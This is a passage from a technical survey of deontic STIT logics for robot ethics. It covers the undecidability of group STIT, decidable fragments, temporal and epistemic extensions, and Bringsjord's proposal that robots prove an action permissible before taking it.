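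A first-order theorem prover can still confirm valid formulas of group STIT, since the conditions on its models and the truth conditions of its operators are all first-order. Group STIT is therefore semi-decidable, but no program can list all the formulas that are not valid.

### No finite list of axioms

Herzig and Schwarzentruber also showed that, for three or more agents, no finite set of axiom schemas generates the theorems of group STIT by modus ponens and necessitation. The proof again relies on the known result that S5ⁿ has no finite axiomatization of this kind for n ≥ 3.

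Suppose group STIT had a finite axiomatization. Deleting the operator [N] from its axioms leaves formulas that are valid in S5ⁿ, because on a grid [N]p just means p. These shortened axioms also suffice to derive every theorem A of S5ⁿ. In group STIT, one can prove that the conditions □([N]p ↔ p) imply A. Deleting [N] from each line of that proof turns the conditions into □(p ↔ p), which is provable, so A is provable too. S5ⁿ would then have a finite axiomatization after all.

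In 1998, Yde Venema axiomatized S5ⁿ with finitely many schemas and a less standard "rectangle rule", which derives a formula from another that contains an additional letter. Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture that a similar system exists for group STIT. Such a system would provide another way to list the theorems, but it would not make the logic decidable.

### Two agents, or a limit on choices

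A conjecture by Herzig and Schwarzentruber implies that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two agents. A short argument that is not in their paper confirms this case.

We can again arrange the worlds in a table, with agent 1's choices as rows and agent 2's as columns. Each box may hold many worlds. If a formula with s subformulas is true at some world, we keep that world. In each box, for each subformula that is false at some world there, we also keep one such world. If this leaves a box empty, we keep any one of its worlds. Every subformula keeps its truth value at the remaining worlds, because whenever [1]q, [2]q, [12]q or □q was false at one of them, a world where q is false remains in the relevant boxes. Each box now holds at most s + 1 worlds.

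We can then replace each box with a single point and use separate letters to record whether p is true at the box's first world, second world and so on. This reduces the problem to S5 × S5, which is decidable in nondeterministic exponential time. Introducing a new letter for each subformula, as Balbiani and colleagues did, keeps the translation short. Since individual STIT with two agents is already NEXPTIME-hard, the group operator does not increase the complexity.

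The same selection of worlds works for more agents, but it only reduces group STIT to S5ⁿ. It proves decidability if each agent has at most k choices, because there are then at most kⁿ boxes with at most s + 1 worlds each, and an algorithm can check every model up to that size. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* reaches a similar conclusion by embedding group STIT with a bounded number of actions in a logic that has the finite model property.

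The undecidability theorem concerns formulas that must hold however many choices the agents have. A designer who can list the robots' options in advance can still keep groups in the logic, because three robots with four choices each, for example, have only 64 combinations.

### What a group ought to do

Adding obligations to group STIT cannot make it decidable if the extension is *conservative*, meaning that both logics have the same obligation-free theorems. An algorithm that decided the extended logic would then also decide group STIT.

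The lack of a finite axiomatization need not carry over in this way, because a finite list of axioms for a larger language may use the new operators to derive theorems that don't contain them. But it does carry over for the dominance ought. If all histories have the same value, no choice dominates another, and O_i p means the same as □p. So if a finite list of schemas axiomatized group STIT with O_i, replacing O_i with □ throughout would give a finite list that axiomatizes group STIT itself, which is impossible for three or more agents.

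Horty's 2001 book also defines obligations for groups. The definition compares a group's joint choices as O_i compares an agent's choices, except that the states are now the choices of everyone outside the group. In the earlier example of two hospital robots whose medicines are dangerous in combination, neither robot had a duty of its own. As a group, they have four joint choices, and the best one strictly dominates the others. So together they ought to see to it that robot 2 gives its medicine and robot 1 does not.

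This makes it a violation if neither robot acts, which is the result the hospital would want. But it still gives neither robot an individual duty, so someone must decide how to divide a group's duty among its members.

Tamminga and colleagues show that this gap is general. As we saw, if only the outcomes without a collision count as ideal, neither cyclist has a duty to keep to a particular side, but as a group they ought to avoid a collision. If instead only the two collisions count as ideal, each cyclist may still keep to either side, but as a group they ought to collide. No formula about individual obligations and group agency distinguishes the two situations, although the group's duties are opposite. Statements about what a group ought to do therefore cannot be reduced to statements about what its members ought to do, even with the help of [J].

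In 2008, Barteld Kooi and Tamminga studied obligations of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that p" and characterized when such obligations can conflict. Outcomes can rank differently according to each group's interests, which answers part of Bartha's objection to a single scale of values.

Few decidability results exist for these logics. Tamminga and colleagues list metalogical results such as Murakami's completeness theorem for individual obligations and Herzig and Schwarzentruber's theorem for groups without obligations, but no decidability theorem for collective obligations. Group STIT is undecidable, but this does not by itself show that Tamminga and colleagues' logic is too. They require each agent to have finitely many actions and each combination of actions to have one outcome, so [N]p ↔ p is valid in their logic but not in group STIT.

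Finite models also reverse the usual problem, because a program can go through them all and list every formula that fails in one, but perhaps no program can list the valid formulas. If none can, the logic has no axiomatization, finite or infinite, that a computer could use. A fixed limit on the number of actions removes the problem, because only finitely many models need checking.

Edi Pavlović and Frederik Van De Putte presented a labelled sequent calculus for two agents in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), the proceedings edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues. The language of the calculus can express that an agent, or the pair, is performing an admissible action. They proved the calculus sound and complete after dropping the requirement of finitely many actions, and they describe such calculi as a step towards proofs of decidability.

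### Restricting the groups

A designer may not need an operator for every set of agents. Herzig and Schwarzentruber state that satisfiability is NP-complete if the permitted groups form a chain, such as ∅, {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Each larger group's choices then subdivide those of the group before it, and the method of selecting worlds for a single agent works again. A chain might suit a team that gains one robot at each stage of a task, but not one where any two robots may have to cooperate.

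For families of groups in general, they conjecture that undecidability begins when three groups and their three pairwise intersections are all different. The pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition, because their pairwise intersections are {2}, {3} and {1}. A family that contains only the individual agents and the group of all agents does not meet it, and several temporal logics use just that family.

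Another approach limits how operators can be nested, since the undecidability proof needs nesting to move through the grid along one coordinate after another. In 2011, Emiliano Lorini and Schwarzentruber studied a decidable and finitely axiomatizable fragment that was still expressive enough to formalize regret, which concerns what one could have done instead. Marc Pauly's coalition logic goes further and merges possibility, group choice and the next moment into one operator, "coalition J can make p true next". Its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete, but it describes only what coalitions can do, not what they are doing.

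In *Plan-restricted group STIT logic*, Khaitovich also objects to group STIT on philosophical grounds, because it treats any set of people as a group, even if they have never met. Many philosophers think a group needs a shared intention. In his logic, a set of agents J acts as a group only at worlds compatible with its plan. At other worlds, [J]⊥ is true, where ⊥ is a contradiction.

LIRa Seminar's *Fixing group STIT* (2023), the slides of a talk on the same logic, gives the example of two captives who must play rock-paper-scissors every morning. The loser dies, but a draw spares both until the next day. They agree to show the same sign, so they act as a group in only three of the nine possible outcomes.

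Khaitovich sketches arguments that this logic is decidable and finitely axiomatizable, but neither claim can be right for three or more agents if the models are as he defines them. Individual agents are independent in his models, and in some of the models every set of agents can act as a group everywhere. The formula □¬[N]⊥ requires this, because every subgroup of an active group is active. The models that satisfy it are the ordinary models of group STIT, so a formula of group STIT is satisfiable exactly when its conjunction with □¬[N]⊥ is satisfiable in Khaitovich's logic. An algorithm that decides his logic would therefore also decide group STIT, and adding ¬[N]⊥ as an axiom to a finite axiomatization of his logic would give a finite axiomatization of group STIT.

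The printed axiom [J ∩ K]p ↔ [J][K]p, given above, causes a separate problem. For J = {1, 2}, K = {1} and p = ⊥, it implies that agents 1 and 2 always act as a group, which the logic was meant to avoid.

The slides also describe a system that adds an operator for "at every other world" and has finitely many axioms and a nonstandard rule. This system contains all of group STIT, so it is undecidable too.

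Independence and groups cause undecidability only in combination. Individual STIT has independence and is decidable, and Khaitovich notes that a logic with S5 operators and their intersections but no independence is also decidable. Restoring decidability therefore requires weakening one of the two or limiting the number of choices.

### Asimov's First Law

Isaac Asimov's First Law of robotics says that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues gave this formula as the sort of formalization it requires, in a note explaining why their own example used a simpler logic:

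∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → O_x ¬p)).

For every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The formula quantifies over states of affairs and over agents, including the agent in the subscript of O.

It is also stronger than it looks. In Horty's logic ought implies can, so the law implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human. If an earthquake injures someone and a robot could not have prevented the injury, the law contradicts the facts. Replacing O_x ¬p with O_x ¬[x]p would require only that the robot not bring about the injury itself, but it would lose the clause about inaction.

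First-order logic, which quantifies over individuals, is undecidable with just one two-place predicate, such as Injurious. A deontic logic that extends it conservatively is therefore undecidable too, even for formulas without deontic operators.

Limiting the language to one-place predicates, such as Robot and Human, does not make it decidable. First-order logic with only one-place predicates is decidable, but Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding possibility and necessity makes it undecidable. The formula ◇(F(x) ∧ G(y)) relates x to y, so it can serve as a two-place predicate.

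### Replacing quantifiers with lists

*Grounding* removes the quantifiers by writing out a rule for every object on a finite list. With two robots, two patients and ten relevant states of affairs, the First Law becomes 40 formulas without quantifiers. One of them might be

injurious_overdose_patient1 → O_1 ¬overdose,

where the antecedent is now a single letter. Murakami's logic can decide what follows from these formulas. The number of instances grows quickly, however, and a rule with four quantifiers over 100 objects has 100 million.

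Whether grounding changes the meaning depends on the rule. Suppose that all quantifiers over individuals are universal and stand at the front, that the language has no function symbols such as "the supervisor of x", and that the robot asks only about listed objects. Then the grounded rule gives the same answers as the original, even if other objects exist, because we can delete unlisted individuals from a relational counter-model without changing the truth values of the rule or the question.

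The rule "for every patient, some robot ought to monitor that patient" is different, because the robot with the duty may be one of those we deleted. Grounding turns this rule into "robot 1 ought to monitor the patient or robot 2 ought to", which assumes that the list of robots is complete. That assumption fails when a robot arrives from another ward.

The designer must also fix the size of the list, because assuming only that the number of robots is finite makes validity not even semi-decidable. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can enumerate the first-order formulas that are valid in all finite domains.

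### Quantifying over states of affairs

In the First Law, the variable p names a state of affairs in Injurious(p, y) but stands for a sentence in O_x ¬p. Grounding works if p ranges over a fixed list of propositional letters. Alternatively, we can treat "injurious to y" as an operator on sentences and adopt the law as an axiom schema, with an instance for every formula p. The language then needs no quantifier over states of affairs, but the law covers only states of affairs that the language can describe, and decidability has to be proved again for the logic with the new schema.

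The strongest reading lets p range over all sets of worlds. Kit Fine showed in 1970 that S5 remains decidable under this reading, but the logic with two agents does not. In a table with agent 1's choices as rows and agent 2's as columns, a set of cells is a relation between rows and columns. Quantifying over all such sets therefore means quantifying over relations, which gives the language the power of second-order logic. No program can list the valid formulas of second-order logic, so a robot could not rely on finding a proof even when a formula is valid.

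### Systems that accept undecidability

Some logicians keep the quantifiers because they want to represent rules that require them. In *term-modal* deontic logics, the subscript of an obligation operator can be a variable, as in O_x. Stef Frijters, in the volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues, explains that these logics can quantify over both those who bear an obligation and those to whom they owe it. A hospital could use this to distinguish a robot's duty to its patient from its duty to the hospital.

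Frijters reduces several of these logics to standard first-order modal logics, in which a predicate plays the role that the letter g_i played in the reduction of Horty's logic. He compares the result to Leibniz's analysis of the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. The reduction simplifies the language but does not make the logics decidable, because first-order modal logic is undecidable too.

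Quantifying over the subscripts makes basic term-modal logic undecidable, even if the only other symbols are propositional letters. But Anantha Padmanabha and R. Ramanujam showed in 2019 that the two-variable fragment is decidable. Once p is grounded, the First Law needs only x and y, so this fragment might accommodate it. Their result does not cover independence of agents or the dominance ought, which would need a separate proof.

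The *deontic cognitive event calculus* gives up more decidability. It combines a first-order theory of events and time with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Its obligations are conditional on a situation, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say avoids the standard contradictions of an unconditional ought. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), they used the calculus to formalize the doctrine that an action with both good and bad effects can be permissible if the good outweighs the bad and the agent neither intends the bad effects nor uses them as a means.

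Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider propositional models not expressive enough for this task. Formalizing the doctrine requires quantifiers over numbers, to compare amounts of good and harm, and mental operators that apply to quantified statements. They also reject systems without mental operators, since those systems can produce inconsistencies when used to represent knowledge and belief. Their calculus includes all the proof rules of first-order logic, so it is undecidable for the reason given above.

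To find proofs in practice, they wrote ShadowProver, which alternates between an ordinary first-order prover and rules for the mental and deontic operators. Before each call to the first-order prover, it temporarily replaces each formula that begins with such an operator with a single letter. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates would be faster but can lead to inconsistencies. Encoding the whole proof system in first-order logic is accurate but, they report, extremely slow.

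They tested the system on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. The system permits diverting the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, but not pushing someone in front of it, because that uses the person's death as a means of saving the two.

Undecidability matters here because some of the doctrine's conditions are negative. The action must not be forbidden, and the agent must not intend any bad effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define compliance through what the system can prove from the agent's information, so checking a negative condition means showing that no proof of the opposite exists. A first-order prover can sometimes show this, but no prover can do so in every case where it is true. If the search is still running when the robot has to act, the robot has not determined whether the action is permissible.

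## Adding time, knowledge and belief

Duties often extend over time, as when a robot has to monitor a patient until a nurse takes over. An agent may also lack the information it needs to do its duty. Logicians have extended Horty's logic to cover both time and knowledge, and several of the resulting logics are decidable. The search through finite models needs some changes, because a model of unending time is infinite.

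### Obligations on a branching timeline

The relational models described earlier cover a single moment. Van Berkel and Lyon put the tree of moments back. Each world in their models belongs to one moment and has earlier and later worlds, and at every moment each agent has its own choice cells and acceptable worlds. The language gains three operators:

- Gp: p is true at every later world on this history. Fp, short for ¬G¬p, means that p is true at some later world.
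- Hp: p is true at every earlier world.
- [N]p: all the agents together see to it that p.

The axioms for choice and obligation come from Murakami's logic. The tree requires some new axioms, such as F◇p → ⟨N⟩Fp, which means that if p will be possible at some later moment, then some history compatible with everyone's present choices leads to p. This axiom expresses the rule that no present choice can separate histories that share a later moment.

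The tree must also contain no moment that lies in its own future. Modal axioms cannot express this kind of condition, so van Berkel and Lyon adapt a rule of inference due to Dov Gabbay. Under this rule, A is a theorem if it follows from the assumption that p, a letter not occurring in A, is false throughout the present moment and true at all earlier and later ones. The assumption distinguishes the present moment from all earlier and later ones, which is possible only if the moment is not in its own future.

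The resulting system is sound and complete, but van Berkel and Lyon left open whether it is decidable. Every moment has a later one and time never loops, so all the models are infinite, and an algorithm that searched for finite models would find none.

### Two values are too few

Murakami showed that the values 0 and 1 are enough at a single moment. Over time they cause a problem if, as in Horty's and Murakami's models, each value is assigned to a whole history. If all histories through a moment have the same value, then, as we have seen, the only obligations are about what is settled, and nobody can violate those. As time passes, histories drop out and none are added, so the remaining ones still have equal values and no agent ever again has an obligation it could violate.

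This happens easily. Suppose two robots each have two choices and a duty that one choice fulfils and the other violates. Van Berkel and Lyon show that the values 0 and 1 allow only three patterns. The last column gives the only case where the robots can have further duties they could violate.

| Values if both comply | Values if exactly one complies | Values if neither complies | Further duties are possible only if |
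|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | all 1 | at least one 0 | neither complied |
| at least one 1 | all 0 | all 0 | both complied |
| all 1 | any | all 0 | exactly one complied |

So these values cannot represent a hospital where the robots have more work to do tomorrow regardless of what they did today. They also cannot represent most *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which arise when an agent has violated an earlier obligation. An example is the duty to report a missed dose.

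One remedy is to assign values separately at each moment, and another is to use more than two numbers. The problem does not affect Van Berkel and Lyon's proof that relational models and models with values validate the same formulas, because the proof attaches values to worlds rather than to whole histories.

### "Next" and "until"

Shuge Rong and Yifeng Ding, in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, obtained both completeness and decidability for a logic where time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their models are *interpreted systems*, which computer scientists use to describe distributed programs. A formula is true or false at a history h and a time t. Besides □, [i], [N] and O_i, the language has two temporal operators:

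- Xp is true at h and t if p is true at h and t + 1.
- U(p, q) is true at h and t if p is true on h now or at some later time, and q is true at every time from now until just before then.

U(p, q) means that p is true sooner or later and q holds until then. U(p, ⊤), where ⊤ stands for any tautology, means only that p is true sooner or later.

The models satisfy nine conditions, and eight of them have a matching axiom.

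| | Condition | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Histories share a moment only at the same time | none |
| D1 | Each choice cell lies within one moment | □p → [i]p |
| D2 | Every combination of the agents' choices is possible | (◇[1]p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]pₙ) → ◇([1]p₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]pₙ) |
| D3 | Histories share a joint cell exactly when every agent makes the same choice on both | ([1]p₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]pₙ) → [N](p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) |
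| D4 | If two histories share a moment at t + 1, every agent made the same choice on both at t | [N]Xp → X□p |
| D5 | Acceptable histories pass through the present moment | □p → O_i p |
| D6 | Each agent has at least one acceptable history | O_i p → ¬O_i ¬p |
| D7 | Acceptable histories form whole choice cells | O_i p → O_i[i]p |
| D8 | Acceptability is the same from every history through the moment | O_i p → □O_i p |

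Two further axioms govern time. The first, X¬p ↔ ¬Xp, holds because each history has exactly one next step. The second, U(p, q) ↔ (p ∨ (q ∧ XU(p, q))), expresses "until" in terms of the current step and the next. By a rule of induction, if r → (¬p ∧ Xr) is a theorem, so is r → ¬U(p, q), because once r holds, it holds at every later step and rules out p at each one.

Part of the motivation is legal. Wesley Hohfeld distinguished duties from *powers*, which are abilities to change who has which duties. Suppose that b has offered to sell a phone to a. Let p₁ be "a pays the price" and p₂ "b hands over the phone". Then a has the power

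◇[a]X(O_a[a]p₁ ∧ O_b[b]p₂).

By accepting, a can give both agents a duty at the next step that neither has now. The X is needed because D8 makes present duties settled, so nobody can change them at the moment they apply. Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ stands for physical possibility, which Hohfeld wanted to distinguish from legal power.

### A debt with interest

Suppose agent a borrows money with no fixed repayment date but must pay interest every year until the principal is repaid. Let q be "the principal is repaid" and p be "a pays this year's interest". Rong and Ding formalize the arrangement as U(q, O_a[a]p). On one possible history, a misses the interest payment in year 1 and repays the principal in year 3.

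| Year | q | O_a[a]p | p | U(q, O_a[a]p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | false | true |

The unfolding axiom lets us check the last column from the bottom up. In year 3 the formula is true because q is. In year 2 it is true because a has the duty to pay interest and the formula is true in the following year. The same reasoning applies to years 1 and 0. The missed payment makes no difference, since the formula requires only that a have the duty, not that a fulfil it. A separate formula, O_a[a]p ∧ ¬[a]p, expresses the violation and is true in year 1.

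The truth condition for "until" also requires q to come true eventually. On a history where a never repays the principal, U(q, O_a[a]p) is false, even if a owes interest forever. This is too strong for a loan contract, because signing the contract doesn't guarantee repayment. The weaker formula U(q, O_a[a]p) ∨ ¬U(¬O_a[a]p, ⊤) also allows the case where the duty never ends.

The logic does not make a missed payment fall due the following year. Rong and Ding point out that it has no non-trivial principles connecting obligation with time. For unpaid interest to carry over, one must add a premise such as (O_a[a]p ∧ ¬[a]p) → XO_a[a]r, where r stands for "a pays the arrears". Jan Broersen and Julien Brunel have studied a logic where obligations do carry over, but only for a single agent.

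### From finite structures to infinite histories

To prove completeness, we again start from a consistent formula A and build a model where it is true. Rong and Ding's proof has five steps.

1. **Start from maximal consistent sets.** As in the proof for Horty's logic, each world is a maximal consistent set of formulas. But one such set may contain U(p, ⊤) together with ¬p, X¬p, XX¬p and so on. It is consistent because a proof uses only finitely many formulas, and any finite number of them could be true together. Yet p never comes true, although U(p, ⊤) requires it.
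2. **Merge worlds.** List the subformulas of A and their negations, and add [i]B for each O_i B and XU(B, C) for each U(B, C). Merge two worlds if they agree on the whole list and if, in addition, the same combinations of listed formulas occur within their moments. The extra requirement is new. It ensures that merged worlds come from moments with the same possibilities, so that conditions such as independence survive.
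3. **Check "until".** Suppose that a merged world contains U(p, q), but no path through worlds with q leads to p. Only finitely many worlds are reachable along such paths, and a finite formula describes each of them. Let r be the disjunction of these descriptions. Then r excludes p, and the next step leads either to r again or to a world with neither p nor q. The rule of induction then yields r → ¬U(p, q), which contradicts the supposition.
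4. **Unwind the structure.** A merged world may have several successors, and paths may loop. The histories of the new model are the infinite paths on which every "until" formula on the list is eventually fulfilled.
5. **Repair the joint choices.** After merging, [N] may still separate two worlds where every agent makes the same choice, which violates D3. To remove the violation, we split each action into copies, as if the agent also voted for one of the joint cells.

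The voting rule in step 5 must not give any single agent new power. With three or more agents, a joint cell wins if all agents, or all but one, vote for it. Otherwise a default cell wins. With two agents and ten joint cells numbered 0 to 9, the winning cell's number is the last digit of the sum of their votes. Under both rules, however one agent votes, the others can still produce any result.

No rule can do this for one agent, because that agent's vote would decide everything. Rong and Ding state their theorem for any number of agents, but it fails for a single agent, where D3 makes [N]p → [1]p valid and the axioms provide only the converse. Adding [N]p → [1]p as an axiom repairs the proof, since [N] and [1] then mean the same.

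Decidability follows from the same construction. The algorithm searches for finite structures like the one in step 2, rather than for models, and checks whether they can be unwound. If the list has s formulas, there are up to 2ˢ combinations that a world could satisfy, and up to 2 to the power 2ˢ sets of combinations that a moment could contain. Five formulas allow over four billion such sets. Rong and Ding therefore get a memory bound that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which they call very rough. They believe the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete but do not prove it.

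The operator [N] does not make this logic undecidable, because the language has no operators for groups of intermediate size, and the proof that group STIT is undecidable relies on them.

### What "until" costs

*Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) uses a different method for temporal STIT without obligation or [N]. It constructs an automaton that accepts exactly the tree-shaped models of a given formula. An algorithm then decides satisfiability by testing whether the automaton accepts any tree. Rong and Ding report that satisfiability in this logic is 2-EXPTIME-complete. The language contains CTL*, a logic for verifying programs, whose satisfiability problem was already known to be 2-EXPTIME-hard.

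According to Boudou and Lorini, the problem is just NEXPTIME-complete if "next" is the only temporal operator. STIT without temporal operators has the same complexity for two or more agents. A designer who can state every deadline as a fixed number of steps therefore avoids the added complexity of "until".

Adding obligations changes neither bound. The earlier translation replaced O_i B with □(g_i → B). This does not work in Boudou and Lorini's models, where a letter has the same truth value on every history through a moment, so g_i cannot mark only some of the present choices as acceptable. But at the next moment, g_i can mean "agent i's last choice was acceptable". We therefore replace O_i B with □(Xg_i → B) and require ◇Xg_i and □(Xg_i → [i]Xg_i) at the present moment and at all later moments that the formula can reach.

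The two kinds of temporal model do not validate the same formulas. Boudou and Lorini's models contain every infinite path through the tree, whereas an interpreted system may leave some out. Suppose the borrower can postpone repayment every year. If every path counts as a history, there is a history where the borrower never repays. An interpreted system can contain a history for repayment in year 0, one for year 1 and so on, without the one where the borrower postpones forever. It is then settled that the borrower will repay the loan, even though the borrower always has the option of waiting. Rong and Ding leave open which kind of model better suits reasoning about duties.

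### Duties an agent does not know how to fulfil

In Horty's account, an agent's obligations depend on what it can do, not on what it knows. Suppose a robot faces a medicine cabinet with two buttons, and a setting it cannot see determines which one opens the cabinet. Under either setting, the robot has a choice that guarantees an open cabinet, so ◇[i]open is true. If opening the cabinet is better than leaving it closed, the robot ought to open it. It violates this duty if it presses the wrong button, although few people would blame it.

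We can express what is missing with an operator K_i for "agent i knows that". K_i p is true if p is true in every situation that agent i cannot distinguish from the actual one. The robot knows how to open the cabinet if ◇K_i open is true, meaning that one of its choices would open the cabinet in every situation it considers possible. None of its choices would. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) hold in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* that an agent who does not know how to fulfil an obligation should in principle be excused for not fulfilling it.

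The logic has three kinds of obligation for each agent. The *objective* ought is Horty's. The *subjective* ought also uses dominance, but compares choices across all situations the agent cannot tell apart. The *doxastic*, or belief-based, ought depends on which choices have the highest expected value given the agent's probabilities.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the difference with a case inspired by the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach but deadly after a meal. A patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong and the doctor does not find out. The doctor gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. The values are as follows.

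| | Empty stomach | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor gives the anaesthetic** | 1 | −1 |
| **Doctor withholds it** | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, she ought to have withheld the anaesthetic, since the patient had eaten. She had no subjective duty either way, because giving it was better in one of the situations and worse in the other. If she assigned probability x to the stomach being empty, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic was x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, compared with 0 for withholding it. She therefore had a doxastic duty to give it if x was above one half. In that case, giving it violated her objective duty but fulfilled her doxastic duty, which is a reason to excuse her.

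In this logic, an agent always knows its doxastic duties and how to fulfil them. But the definition of expected value has a weakness. It uses probabilities conditional on the agent's information, which includes its own choice, so the choice can count as evidence about the situation. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variant where giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient's stomach is empty, while both are worth 0 if the patient has eaten. Giving dominates, so it is a subjective duty. But if the doctor thinks that nine out of ten patients she anaesthetizes have eaten, and that nine out of ten she refuses have not, giving has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding 0.9, so she has a doxastic duty to withhold. Ignoring such a correlation led to bad advice in the earlier example of the student who could study or slack, but here it is no reason to withhold, because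 the doctor's choice does not affect what the patient has eaten.

The logic can also express what an agent would believe after learning something new. "Agent i believes p given q" means that i assigns probability 1 to p, conditional on q and on its information. Ordinary probability theory leaves this conditional probability undefined if q has probability 0, so agents could never learn anything they had ruled out. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division.

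### Complete, but for which models?

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that their proof system is sound, complete and decidable, and give the proofs in a separate appendix. The decidability proof again uses filtration and the finite model property. But the completeness theorem covers a more general class of models than those just described. These more general models have a separate set of values for each of the three kinds of obligation.

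If all three kinds of duty use the same values, an agent cannot have a subjective duty to see to it that p and an objective duty to see to it that ¬p. Let K be an objectively optimal choice. If K is not also subjectively optimal, then some subjectively optimal choice dominates it subjectively. That choice is at least as good as K in every situation the agent considers possible, including the actual one, so it is objectively optimal too. Either way, at least one choice is optimal in both senses, and the two duties would require it to guarantee both p and ¬p, which is impossible.

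With separate values, the objective values can favour one choice and the subjective values another, so both duties can hold together. Since the proof system is sound for these models, it cannot prove that the duties exclude each other. That principle is valid in the models with shared values, so the system is incomplete for them, and an algorithm that decides which formulas the system can prove will wrongly classify the principle as invalid. Decidability for the models with shared values would need a separate proof.

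### States marked as correct or faulty

In *Deontic Interpreted Systems* (2003), Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot divided each agent's possible internal states into those that comply with its specification and those that do not, rather than comparing choices. O_i p means that p is true in every state of the whole system where agent i complies, and K_i p means that p is true in every state of the system where agent i's internal state is the same as now. They gave a complete axiomatization of these obligations, which is a strengthened form of SDL.

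They also introduced an operator for what agent i knows on the assumption that agent j is working correctly. Suppose a sender keeps transmitting a bit over an unreliable line until it gets an acknowledgement, but a faulty receiver may acknowledge a bit that never arrived. When an acknowledgement comes, the sender knows that the bit arrived only on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly.

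We can again use the letter g_i to see why such a logic is decidable. If g_i means "agent i complies", O_i p becomes "g_i → p is true in every state", and the sender's conditional knowledge becomes K_i(g_j → p). The result is a standard logic of knowledge with an operator for truth in every state and the condition that an agent's compliance depends only on its internal state. This logic has the finite model property and does not use independence of agents.

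The condition on compliance makes O_i p → O_i K_i p valid, much as D7 in Rong and Ding's logic makes O_i p → O_i[i]p valid. If p is true whenever a robot complies, then the robot knows that p whenever it complies. This is acceptable as a fact about specifications but would be strange as a principle about duties in general.

### Obligations to perform named actions

In the logics so far, an agent ought to see to it that some statement is true. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) attaches obligations to actions instead. In the paper's Deontic Action Model Logic, O_i(α | p) means that agent i ought to perform action α under the condition p. The formula is true only if p is true after the action and no available alternative has a higher expected value. The logic represents an action by its effect on information. Performing the action removes the worlds where its preconditions fail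 and may reduce the agents' uncertainty.

One of Cignarale's examples is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If rescuers block the right shaft, all ten miners survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, one dies. If both locations are equally likely, the expected number of survivors is 5 if they block either shaft and 9 if they block neither. The rescuers ought to block neither, although they know that another action would save all ten, wherever the miners are. Horty's dominance ought does not single out any of the three actions, because none dominates another.

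The logic allows several agents, but only one acts at each decision point. Cignarale leaves simultaneous actions for other work, so the logic does not yet cover two robots that have to choose at the same time.

Cignarale proves soundness and completeness, but does not list decidability among the paper's contributions. The logic of information change that he extends is decidable, because its axioms let us rewrite any formula about actions as one about knowledge alone. Expected values are harder to handle because Cignarale treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, so they depend on how many such worlds there are. If three worlds have the values 0, 0 and 9, their average is 3, but merging the first two raises it to 4.5. Ordinary filtration merges worlds in this way, so it could change which action is obligatory.

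### Joint commitments

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents the commitments of groups geometrically. A point stands for one agent's commitment, a line between two points for a joint commitment of two agents, and a filled triangle for a joint commitment of three. If each pair among Alex, Baldo and Carla privately agrees to come to a party, the model contains the three sides of a triangle but not its interior, because the three have made no commitment as a group.

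The models also distinguish refusal from silence. If Carla declines the invitation, she is committed to staying away, but if she never replies, she has no point in the configuration and no commitment either way.

D_J p means that the agents in group J are jointly committed to p. It is true in a configuration if all members of J are present there and p is true in every configuration that contains the same points for them. Since the configuration itself is one of these, D_J p → p is valid. A group jointly committed to meeting at three o'clock therefore does meet then. This makes D_J closer to "group J sees to it that" than to an obligation, which agents must be able to violate.

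A second version of the logic adds actions that create or cancel commitments. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana prove soundness and completeness for both versions but do not list decidability among their results. A decision procedure seems likely, because the undecidability of group STIT depended on independence of agents, which these models do not require. A procedure for the first version would also cover the second, because the second version's completeness proof uses axioms to rewrite every formula about actions as one without actions.

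## Why a robot that acts on proofs needs a decision procedure

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that before every meaningful action, a robot must have a proof that the action is at least permissible. If such a proof exists, a program that lists the logic's theorems will eventually find it, even if the logic is undecidable. The case for decidability therefore depends on the actions for which no such proof exists.

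### A proof for every action

The method starts with people choosing an ethical code for the robot. The code may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, such as a utilitarian rule for dosing painkillers and an absolute rule about mercy killing. Logicians translate the code into formulas and add two sets of premises. One contains general truths, for example that "later than" is transitive, and the other describes the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital.

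The proofs should establish two conditions:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all relevant obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts.

Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because a robot that behaved well in every trial may still misbehave in the next situation, whereas a correct proof with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. They also want people to be able to read the proofs, so they use natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition, derives something from it and then discharges the supposition, as mathematicians do.

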